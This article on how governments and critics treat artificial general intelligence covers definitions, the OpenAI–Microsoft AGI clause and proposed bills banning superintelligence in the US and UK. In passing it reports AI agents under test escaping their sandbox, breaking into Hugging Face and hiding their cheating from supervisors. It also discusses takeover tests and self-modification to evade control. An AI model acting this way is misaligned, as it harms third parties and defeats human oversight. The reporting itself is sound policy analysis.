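# Artificial general intelligence in policy debates: how governments and critics treat the step beyond generative AI

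## What AGI means and how it entered AI policy

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, rather than at one kind of task. Researchers began using the term in the late 1990s. Since 2023, legislators, regulators and AI companies have also used it when arguing about licences, export controls and outright bans, although for most of that time few people claimed that AGI existed. On 3 September 2026, Greg Brockman, president of ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

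### The terms

Much confusion in this debate comes from a few terms that sound alike. The most familiar is *generative AI*, which covers models that produce text, images, code or other content. ChatGPT runs on such a model. Developers also use these models to build *agents*, programs that carry out a task over many steps without constant supervision.

A *general-purpose AI model* is a legal category in the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024. The category covers models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, whatever products other firms later build on them. One example is GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model that could both translate letters and debug programs.

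In the EU's AI Act, "general" describes breadth of use, and the threshold is low. According to one of the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, a model should count as general enough if it has at least a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) and its developer trained it by self-supervision on a large amount of data. A laptop can run a model of that size. A model can therefore be general-purpose in law while doing most of its tasks worse than a competent adult, and the Act does not define AGI.

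A *frontier model* is one at or near the highest capability available at the time, so the models that qualify change from year to year. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but no longer was by September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

AGI has no agreed definition, as IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* still noted in 2026. The definition at the top of this section is close to the one in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), a survey of experts by Jonas Schuett and colleagues, who conceded that theirs was vague. An example of AGI would be a single system that could replace both an accountant and a structural engineer and do each job as well as they did.

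*Superintelligence* is more capable than AGI and far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. An example would be a system that outclassed the leading specialists in medicine, law and physics. A chess program that no grandmaster can beat does not qualify, because it can only play chess. Politicians do not always distinguish superintelligence from AGI. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes a US Senate bill whose summary uses "artificial superintelligence" to include systems that only match people across a broad range of tasks, which is the definition of AGI.

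The last term, *recursive self-improvement*, means AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building their successors. The idea is older than the others. In a 1965 paper that Gizmodo quotes, the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities could design still better machines. A modest current example is GPT-6 Astra, the first model for which OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising training.

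Writers use the phrase in a loose and a strict sense, so the process can have begun in one sense and still be approaching in the other. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, used the loose sense when he wrote in September 2026 that the process "is starting to happen across the industry" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, used the strict sense. It described a stage at which AI systems essentially design and train the next generation with little human involvement, and reported that industry leaders thought this stage was approaching.

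### From research label to company mission

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland. The paper dealt mainly with the danger that self-replicating factories would set off an arms race, but Gubrud thought advanced AI could create much the same danger without nanotechnology. This AI would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and be "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. It did not have to be conscious, as long as it could run a mine or plan a battle in a person's place. Gubrud ended the paper by calling for arms control and an international security system.

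Hardly anyone noticed the phrase, and AI researchers came up with it independently. Ben Goertzel, who did the most to spread it, describes how in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*. Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book they were editing on approaches to AI with broad, human-level abilities. "Real AI" seemed too controversial. "Strong AI" already named a philosophical thesis about whether machines have minds, and its opposite, "weak AI", seemed rude to people who had built systems such as chess computers. Shane Legg, a former employee of Goertzel's who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel used it for the book but did not love it, and has since pointed out that no real intelligence is totally general. (Goertzel recalls that the book appeared in 2005; IBM gives 2007.) Someone pointed out Gubrud's article only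 some years later.

For another decade AGI stayed at the edge of the field. The most important step for policy came in April 2018, when OpenAI's charter committed the company to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Unlike Gubrud's and Goertzel's definitions, this one uses paid work as the measure rather than resemblance to a mind. The charter also promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and help it. A typical condition would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018), published on 10 April, presented the charter as a plan to make machines smarter than people.

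Eight days later, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, gave politicians a milder version in written testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. Clark (2018) introduced OpenAI as a company whose goal was to ensure that "powerful artificial intelligence" benefits everyone, and illustrated its work with a program that played the video game Dota 2.

By 2023, according to Schuett and colleagues, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had the same stated goal. OpenAI had by then begun to use looser wording, AI that is "generally smarter than humans". In April 2026 it published new principles that, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), gave less weight to a future AGI and more to the present and to questions of power. Less than five months later, Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era".

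### From ChatGPT to the legislatures

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within months people who had never read a paper on AI had used a system that seemed able to discuss anything. In the spring of 2023, two open letters brought the old worry about AGI into newspapers. One asked for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and the other placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. On 16 May, a subcommittee of the US Senate's Judiciary Committee questioned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who proposed a new agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability. This was an unusual request from a company head, and it set the pattern for later American proposals, in which a rule's trigger (the observable condition that makes it take effect) is how capable a system is.

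The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act regulated AI mainly by use, with heavier duties for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Models with many possible uses fit this scheme poorly. National governments added provisions on "general purpose" AI to their version in late 2022, and the European Parliament added rules for "foundation models" in June 2023. That December, negotiators settled on the current category, "general-purpose AI models". The duties on providers of these models began to apply in August 2025.

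Schuett and colleagues, who surveyed experts between 26 April and 8 May 2023, noted that a few policymakers used the term "AGI", while others referred to general-purpose systems, foundation models or generative AI. Those broader terms also covered the companies trying to build AGI, so a legislator could regulate an AGI developer without believing in AGI, or without saying so publicly. The 51 experts who responded, from AI companies, universities and civil society, broadly agreed on what such companies should do. For example, 98% at least somewhat agreed that the companies should assess risks before releasing a model and let outsiders audit it. The questions were abstract, as the researchers pointed out, which makes agreement easier.

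After that, the vocabulary spread unevenly. Governments at the first international AI safety summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, preferred "frontier AI", as did California in its 2025 transparency law for the largest developers. In November 2024, however, a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, but as of September no federal statute regulated AI models. The EU had a binding law, but the Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*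 (2026).

### What AI systems can do in December 2026

Leading models now operate software themselves. Axios reported that in OpenAI's demonstration, GPT-6 Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while also booking a tennis court. The company says Astra can also lay out a printed circuit board or draft a tax return from a wage statement. The model helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June that models write most of the code at major AI companies, four years after they could barely produce a coherent line. Astra is also the first model that OpenAI has rated "critical" for cybersecurity, which means it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. These systems also do some things their makers did not intend. In an incident that OpenAI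 disclosed in July, hundreds of agents under test got out of their closed environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. Brockman announced that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently a system adapts to unfamiliar problems. The group that tested the model called this meaningful progress but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* (2026).

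### September 2026

Pressure had been building since the summer. At the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies petitioned Washington to back an international framework that could slow development, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August, OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks. By 6 September, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that voluntary slowdowns should become commonplace, as quoted in Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026). On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in posts that 100 million people saw, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). A flurry of proposals followed the next day, including a new federal regulator, a special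 session of Congress and urgent talks with China, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times, *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, and within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. When Congress returned on 14 September, the bills before it included a bipartisan one that would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. The same day, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the superintelligence ban they had announced three weeks earlier.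 The argument was still going at the end of November, when Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for legislation.

### AGI as a policy horizon

In much AI policy, AGI serves as a *policy horizon*, an expected future state that people use to choose present rules, budgets and institutions. Projected sea level plays the same role for a city building a sea wall. A projection for 2100, say, determines the wall's height, the building code for the land behind it and the bond that pays for it, decades before the water arrives. Similarly, a senator who wants a licensing agency in place before companies build AGI is basing a present measure on an expected system, and so is an official who restricts chip exports to keep a rival from building it first. Unlike sea-level rise, which tide gauges measure, progress toward AGI has no measure that everyone accepts.

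The disputes described below concern two questions. The first is what governments should do differently now if they have reason to expect AGI. The second is what they lose by debating policy in terms of AGI, either in the clarity of their laws or in attention to the AI that already affects people.

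## Whether AGI can be defined precisely enough for a law or contract

When a law or contract refers to AGI, a judge, official or arbitrator eventually has to decide whether a particular system qualifies, without an agreed way to measure it. Money or someone's liberty may depend on the answer.

A definition of AGI has to pass four tests to serve as a trigger in a law or contract. People must be able to observe that the condition has been met early enough for the rule to matter. Two competent assessors examining the same system should reach the same answer. It should be hard for a company to meet or escape the definition without changing the thing the rule is about. Someone must have the authority to decide whether the definition has been met.

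The drink-driving limit does well on all of these. A breath test takes a minute, two working devices give nearly the same reading, drivers cannot lower the result by arguing, and everyone knows which court hears the case. But the limit is a crude guide to who drives badly, since some people are dangerous below it and others are fairly steady above it. Legislators accept this inaccuracy because a fixed limit makes the law more certain.

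### What the definitions measure

Under OpenAI's charter, AGI must outperform people at "most economically valuable work", but "most" could refer to tasks, hours or wages. Suppose desk work makes up 45% of the hours people work in some country and 60% of their pay. A system that outperformed people only at desk work would count as AGI if "most" were measured by pay, but not if it were measured by hours. The charter also leaves open which humans the system must outperform, and whether doing the same work more cheaply counts. The definition also becomes harder to apply as AI improves, because once machines do a task for almost nothing, its price falls and it makes up a smaller share of economically valuable work. A system could therefore take over one trade after another and still not meet the definition.

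In *Levels of AGI* (November 2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a series of levels instead of a single threshold. They rated performance separately from generality. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. To count as general, a system must perform at its level across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They placed the ChatGPT of 2023 at "Emerging", the lowest level of general AI, which means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person.

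A legislator could attach a reporting duty to one of these levels and a licence requirement to the next. But Morris and colleagues only described what a good set of tests would look like and left others to build it, so two assessors could place the same model at different levels by choosing different tasks.

In *A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a definition closer to an exam. They define AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Using the theory of human abilities behind many modern IQ tests, they gave equal weight to ten abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% overall, and GPT-5, released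 in August 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories.

A percentage is far easier to put in a statute than "most economically valuable work", but someone would still have to choose the pass mark and how much each ability counts. With a pass mark of 90%, a system could pass while being unable to remember anything from one day to the next. If storing memories counted double, GPT-5's score would drop from 57% to 52%.

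Gaming is harder to deal with, because the rule determines whether companies want a high or a low score. A company will train its model towards the published tests if it earns money when the model counts as AGI. But if building AGI is punishable by prison or dissolution, the company will want a low score, and might sell the model without a long-term memory and let customers add one.

Neither research paper names an official assessor or needed to, since both groups wanted to track progress in a field. Some critics think the concept itself is confused, but it can still work in a contract if the parties agree on a measurable substitute, as OpenAI and Microsoft tried to do.

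### The OpenAI–Microsoft clause

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. For years, their agreement contained a clause under which Microsoft's commercial rights would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording through successive announcements. The clause was consistent with OpenAI's charter, since a company that had promised AGI to all of humanity could not easily sign it over to one investor.

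Until October 2025, only OpenAI's board could declare AGI, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. That met the requirement that someone have authority, but in about the worst way available, because OpenAI stood to recover valuable rights from Microsoft by announcing AGI.

The charter's definition was too loose to settle a dispute on that scale, and the companies evidently knew it. In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported on an undisclosed 2023 agreement, in a passage that Willison quotes. Under the agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

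A profit threshold of $100 billion is an absurd measure of intelligence, since the oil company Saudi Aramco has earned more than that in a single year. It makes more sense as a contract term, because accountants can count profits and because it protected Microsoft from losing its rights before earning its return. But the reported wording referred to the *ability* to generate the profits. An auditor can check past profits, but what a system could earn is a forecast, and OpenAI would have had reason to forecast high and Microsoft to forecast low.

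The agreement of October 2025 brought in outsiders. If OpenAI declared AGI, OpenAI (2025) announced, an independent expert panel would now have to verify the declaration. A good deal still depended on the outcome:

- Microsoft kept its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its cloud service, Azure, remained the only route by which other firms' software could call OpenAI's models, until AGI.
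- The companies would go on sharing revenue until the panel verified AGI, although the payments would be spread over a longer period.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until verification or through 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products now ran through 2032, whether or not AGI arrived.

A panel with no stake in the answer was an improvement. But it could act only after OpenAI had made a declaration, so the company could have prevented a review by not making one. The announcement also did not explain how the companies would choose the panel's members or what definition the panel would apply. In February 2026 the two companies said that the contractual definition and the process for applying it were unchanged, but they again did not publish the definition.

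Two months later the clause was gone. Under the terms Microsoft published on 27 April 2026, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. Willison and other reporters read the phrase about technology progress as the end of the AGI clause.

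The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the immediate reason for renegotiating was OpenAI's plan to sell through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft thought might breach the existing contract. The renegotiation therefore does not by itself show that the companies gave up because they could not define AGI. The terms they chose are more informative. Over seven years, two companies with excellent lawyers had tried a board's judgement, a profit figure and a panel of experts, and they ended up with two calendar dates, a percentage and a cap. Microsoft gave "greater predictability" as one of the benefits.

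### The "AGI era"

By September, an OpenAI executive's claim that AGI had arrived would not change any payments between OpenAI and Microsoft. At the GPT-6 Astra briefing, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger tied to it and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). A year earlier, a formal declaration could have ended Microsoft's exclusivity.

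Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use for training, also declared that AGI had arrived. Brockman shared Huang's post and added that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one", Business Today (2026) reported. That wording is reasonable for describing a gradual change, but it would give a contract that expired on the arrival of AGI three possible expiry dates, one of them in the past and one unknown.

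Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry's claims, objected that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition, and called the announcement a takeover of a scientific question "by corporate fiat". He proposed a ten-point definition and judged that Astra met one or two of the points. Siegler, who is much more impressed by the technology, thinks AGI has become a marketing term and that OpenAI is using it as one.

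Marcus is right that a declaration without a definition cannot be checked, and it matters that OpenAI sells the model and Nvidia the chips. But his own verdict depends just as heavily on which ten points are on the list. Marcus, OpenAI and Nvidia were all judging the same product in the same month, and they largely agreed that it could fill in forms, test software, build websites and update a firm's customer records. They disagreed about whether abilities like these amount to AGI. Nobody had the job of settling that question, and a statute would have to assign it to someone.

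### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On the day of Brockman's announcement, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would make it a crime to build something very close to what Brockman described. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit developing or deploying "artificial superintelligence". It would also pause work on advanced AI until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, with a board of scientific advisers, had its staff and rules in place. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced systems, and its approval before each public release. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found.

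A person who violated the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a legal action that, according to MeriTalk, would force it to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

Reports differ on when the sponsors introduced the bill. MeriTalk gave the date as 3 September, but Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* described it that day as only "forthcoming". The sponsors' release of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, announced that they had introduced it that day, and Sanders's office put a text online. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*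 (2026) still called it "as-yet unnumbered" that afternoon. Congress numbers a bill when a member formally introduces it, so the formal introduction was probably still being processed. The Associated Press judged the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress in Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill lapses if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

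#### Two ways to qualify as superintelligence

A system falls under the ban if it meets either of two tests, called here the performance test and the takeover test. The sponsors changed both in September.

Sanders and Casar's 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set the performance test at equalling or surpassing people's cognitive abilities in "a broad range of domains or tasks". A system also qualified if someone could "easily" modify it to reach that level. By 23 September, the release described an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". A system that equals a competent professional in 40 of 100 domains and is hopeless at the rest would probably meet the earlier definition, but it would not meet the later one because it neither exceeds human performance nor covers most domains. *Sanders superintelligence ban would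 pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) paraphrases the text of the bill itself in the later, narrower form.

The takeover test first covered systems that could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", for example by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government. The later release covers systems able to "destroy or disempower humanity", including by overthrowing the federal government. It drops "undermining", which matters because a good propaganda tool might undermine a government without threatening anybody's survival.

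#### Applying the performance test to a model on sale

GPT-6 Astra went on sale to ChatGPT subscribers within days of the announcement. The model would very likely fall under the 3 September wording. OpenAI advertises it for demanding professional work, from tax returns to circuit boards. A court would find it hard to deny that this is a broad range of tasks, and the model performs at least as well as a competent adult in several of them.

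The narrower wording leaves two large gaps for a court to fill, the meaning of "human" and the list of domains. Astra easily exceeds the typical person at laying out a circuit board, since most adults cannot do it at all, but it may well fall short of an experienced electrical engineer. If the domains are occupations, a jury would hear evidence about accountants and programmers. If they are the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues used, the evidence would cover memory and hearing, and the jury could reach a different conclusion about the same model. A prosecutor could cite Brockman's remarks about the AGI era, and the defence could call Marcus as a witness.

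So a ban on superintelligence may already cover a product that many people use at work, and the new department would then have to supervise its destruction. The sponsors probably do not want that, since Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. But anyone who could face 20 years in prison under the bill would have to rely on its wording to know what it bans.

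Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, had predicted this problem in a late 2025 debate carried in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. Ball imagined a system that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics and was better at coding and legal reasoning than anyone alive. He guessed that it would exist by about 2030 without posing the dangers that supporters of a ban fear, and argued that any statute defining superintelligence would end up banning such systems. His opponent, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, replied that the law does not need to define superintelligence because it can require companies to show that their systems will not cause specified harms. That may well be the better approach, but by proposing it Tegmark effectively concedes that the statute should not use the word.

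Other definitions set the bar higher. The Future of Life Institute's public statement, which Tegmark was arguing for, concerned systems that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". No current model comes near that. A 2025 Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, adds further conditions. According to LegisLetter's summary, *S. 2938*, the systems of concern can also operate on their own for long periods and potentially modify themselves to get around human control. A very able chatbot that waits for instructions would not qualify. The bill would have officials assess such systems, so a mistake about the boundary would matter much less than it would under a ban.

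#### Takeover, precursors and the pause

Nobody can safely test whether a system is able to disempower humanity. Evaluators can test component abilities, such as breaking into networks or deceiving a supervisor, but whether those abilities would be enough to bring down a government is a matter of judgement, and experts differ enormously about it. In the same debate, Ball put the chance of catastrophe at 0.01%, a figure Ball later described as made up on the spot, while Tegmark thought disaster close to certain if nobody regulates the technology.

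The bill therefore also lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which according to Roll Call include a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. These are easier to test but may also be too easy to meet. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* recounts that OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating from their supervisors during the July incident, which looks a lot like deceiving humans. Accounts differ on what happens when a system shows one of these characteristics. Roll Call describes a ban on such systems, whereas Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for officials to watch.

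The temporary pause has a much clearer trigger. It applies to systems trained with 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) or more operations. A company can tell from its own records whether it has crossed that threshold, and an inspector could check those records against the company's chips and electricity bills. Astra is well past the threshold. OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips to train it, and if each managed 400 trillion operations a second, a modest rate for recent hardware, together they would reach 10^25 in about three days. The threshold measures the computing used to train a model rather than what the model can do. Like the drink-driving limit, it is easy to check but measures risk only indirectly.

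In the same week, on 22 September, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that US government documents would from then on use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He said the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. A court would still use the definition in a statute, but the change makes the vocabulary worse for voters and legislators, who now have the same term for a spam filter and a machine that could overthrow the government.

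### The British bill

A bill in the UK Parliament defines superintelligence by the damage it can cause and leaves out human-level ability. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) gives the bill's definition as an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" through its capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities" as they do their work.

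This is a takeover test on a national scale, and it is easier to meet than the American one because a system need not threaten humanity or be good at many things. A specialised hacking program that could shut down police control rooms across the country but could not write a letter would arguably be a superintelligence under the British bill, though it would fail the performance test in the American one. The British definition also seems to exclude a model that could help a terrorist design a deadly virus. The damage to national security might be enormous, but it would come from the virus rather than from any ability to sideline the authorities. The bill's separate powers to monitor and restrict "precursors" might still cover such a model.

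The wording has a clear advantage over "exceeds human cognitive performance" because it describes what people are afraid of. It would not cover a system merely for being better than people at translation or tax advice. But assessors have to predict what a system could do to a state that was trying to stop it. In Britain the answer would depend partly on the quality of the country's own defences, so a model could legally count as a superintelligence because a ministry had failed to update its software.

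More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). It is a private member's bill, proposed by a backbencher without government backing, and few such bills become law. Parliament scheduled its second reading, the first full debate, for 13 November, but the bill is unlikely to get much further, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

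### Whether vague words are good enough

Supporters of a ban can reasonably reply that laws use vague words all the time. TsviBT, a forum user and self-described layman, raised this point in *What could a policy banning AGI look like*, asking how much of a problem a loose definition is. Drivers must take reasonable care, and no statute lists every careless act. The US assault weapons ban of 1994 covered magazines that someone could "readily" convert to hold more than ten rounds, and "readily" is about as exact as "easily" in a rule about modifying AI systems.

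American competition law is an even better precedent. The Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws contracts "in restraint of trade" but hardly explains the phrase. Taken literally, it covers nearly every contract, because a baker who promises all of Tuesday's bread to one café has restrained trade in bread. Over the following decades, the courts decided that the Act forbids only unreasonable restraints, and that some practices, such as price-fixing, are always unreasonable. Although "in restraint of trade" is at least as vague as "most domains", violators can go to prison, and the government used the Act to break up Standard Oil in 1911. The Supreme Court upheld the Act against a complaint of vagueness in 1913.

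This approach has limits. The US Constitution requires a criminal law to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law because judges could not consistently apply its phrase about "serious potential risk". A defendant charged under the takeover test would cite that case. The time courts need to settle a law's meaning is also a problem. The ruling that settled what kind of restraint the Sherman Act forbids came two decades after the Act, whereas AI companies went from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra in three and a half years.

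A lawyer's post on the forum LessWrong, *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, addresses TsviBT's question. The lawyer argues that society can absorb an occasional wrong verdict on whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but not a wrong verdict on a system capable of causing extinction. The lawyer also expects an AGI ban to end up as product-safety law on the European model, with fines, and companies to go as close to the legal limit as they can, as multinationals do with tax. A law that identifies AGI only by the catastrophe it causes also cannot apply until the catastrophe has happened.

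Only some of this applies to the bills of 2026. The American bill threatens prison and dissolution, so a company could not treat the penalty as a business expense. Both takeover tests refer to what a system is *able* to do, so a regulator could in principle act in advance, although proving the ability would be very hard. The point about the harm from errors still applies. But if a wrong verdict could be catastrophic, that is a reason both for precise wording and for a broad definition, whose defenders can fairly say they would rather ban a useful model than miss a dangerous one.

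The lawyer proposes copying nuclear arms control, which relies on quantities such as the 8 kilograms of plutonium that inspectors treat as enough for a bomb. That figure works because physicists know roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs. A threshold set for AI today would be just as precise but much less well founded, since no one knows how much hacking skill or autonomy a system needs before it could overthrow a government. Even so, if the triggers avoid the word AGI, a company can at least know in advance what it may not do.

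The Sanders–Casar bill already contains the means to resolve much of the vagueness. Its pause depends on a numerical threshold, and it would create a department whose scientific advisers could turn "most domains" into a list of tests during the pause. But the permanent ban and its 20-year sentence appear to apply even if that list isn't ready. If Congress made the criminal penalties apply only after the department had published its tests, developers would have fair notice of the offence. Congress would then be using the vague words as it used "restraint of trade" in 1890, to identify a problem for others to solve later.

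## Three accounts of the step from generative AI to AGI

Anyone who has to turn a word like "superintelligence" into a list of tests needs a view on how AGI relates to the models already on sale. Policy writers offer three. Some treat AGI as a new kind of AI that needs its own institutions. Others think today's models are gradually turning into AGI, so a government that supervises these models is already governing AGI at an early stage. A few deny that there is a step to prepare for. The first view could lead a country to back a treaty organisation, the second a laboratory that tests each new model, and the third better-defended hospitals.

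### A separate kind of AI

Jerome Glenn runs the Millennium Project, a think tank that studies the future, and has spent several years trying to get the United Nations to take up AGI. In the Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), he divides AI into narrow, general and super. Narrow AI includes programs that diagnose cancer as well as generative AI that answers questions, writes code and makes films. General AI would edit its own code to become more intelligent, and would solve unfamiliar problems about as well as people or better. Super AI would set its own goals and act beyond human control or understanding.

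Glenn complains that governments have dealt only with narrow AI and have not addressed AGI, which Glenn calls "the big gorilla in the room". By November 2025 the UN General Assembly had passed two resolutions on AI, one proposed by the United States and one by China. The Security Council had held three sessions on the subject, the EU and China had passed laws, and the Council of Europe had a treaty.

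The best reason for treating AGI separately is that its danger has a different origin. Glenn argues that technology used to be dangerous mainly because people misused it, whereas AGI could also do harm without any human involvement. Most regulation targets a person or company that did something wrong, so it is less useful against a system that nobody is directing. Doker (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *The wicked nature of AGI*, using planning theory's concept of a "wicked" problem, one that nobody can define conclusively and where even a failed solution has permanent effects. Doker thinks AGI fits that description and that existing ways of governing technology are inadequate for it.

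Glenn compares narrow AI to a young child, AGI to a teenager and superintelligence to an adult. Parents decide what a young child eats and wears, lose some of that control in adolescence, and have none over an adult. Glenn therefore argues that people who want to shape superintelligence have to concentrate on the transition to AGI.

On this view, AGI needs its own institutions in addition to those that already deal with AI. For *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), the Millennium Project asked an international panel in late 2023 to rate 41 possible rules and five models of global governance, and more than 200 people responded. Under the resulting scheme, a developer would have to prove to auditors that its AGI was safe and aligned with recognised values before a national authority would license it. A UN agency would certify the authority's procedures.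 Software inside the AGI would report continuously to both bodies and pause the AGI if it did something unexpected. Governments could cut off chips and electricity to serious repeat offenders.

Glenn's ideas reached their most prominent audience in May 2025, through a report to the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly. The council consists of the Assembly's former presidents, and dw2 (2025), in *Governance of the transition to AGI*, likens it to the House of Lords. It can give advice but cannot bind any government. Glenn chaired the expert panel, whose members included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The panel warned that AGI could emerge within the decade, according to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025), and asked for a special session of the General Assembly to consider:

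- a global observatory to track progress towards AGI and give governments early warning
- an international system of best practices and certification for secure and trustworthy AGI
- a UN framework convention to set shared objectives, manage the risks and distribute the benefits fairly
- a feasibility study for a UN agency on AGI.

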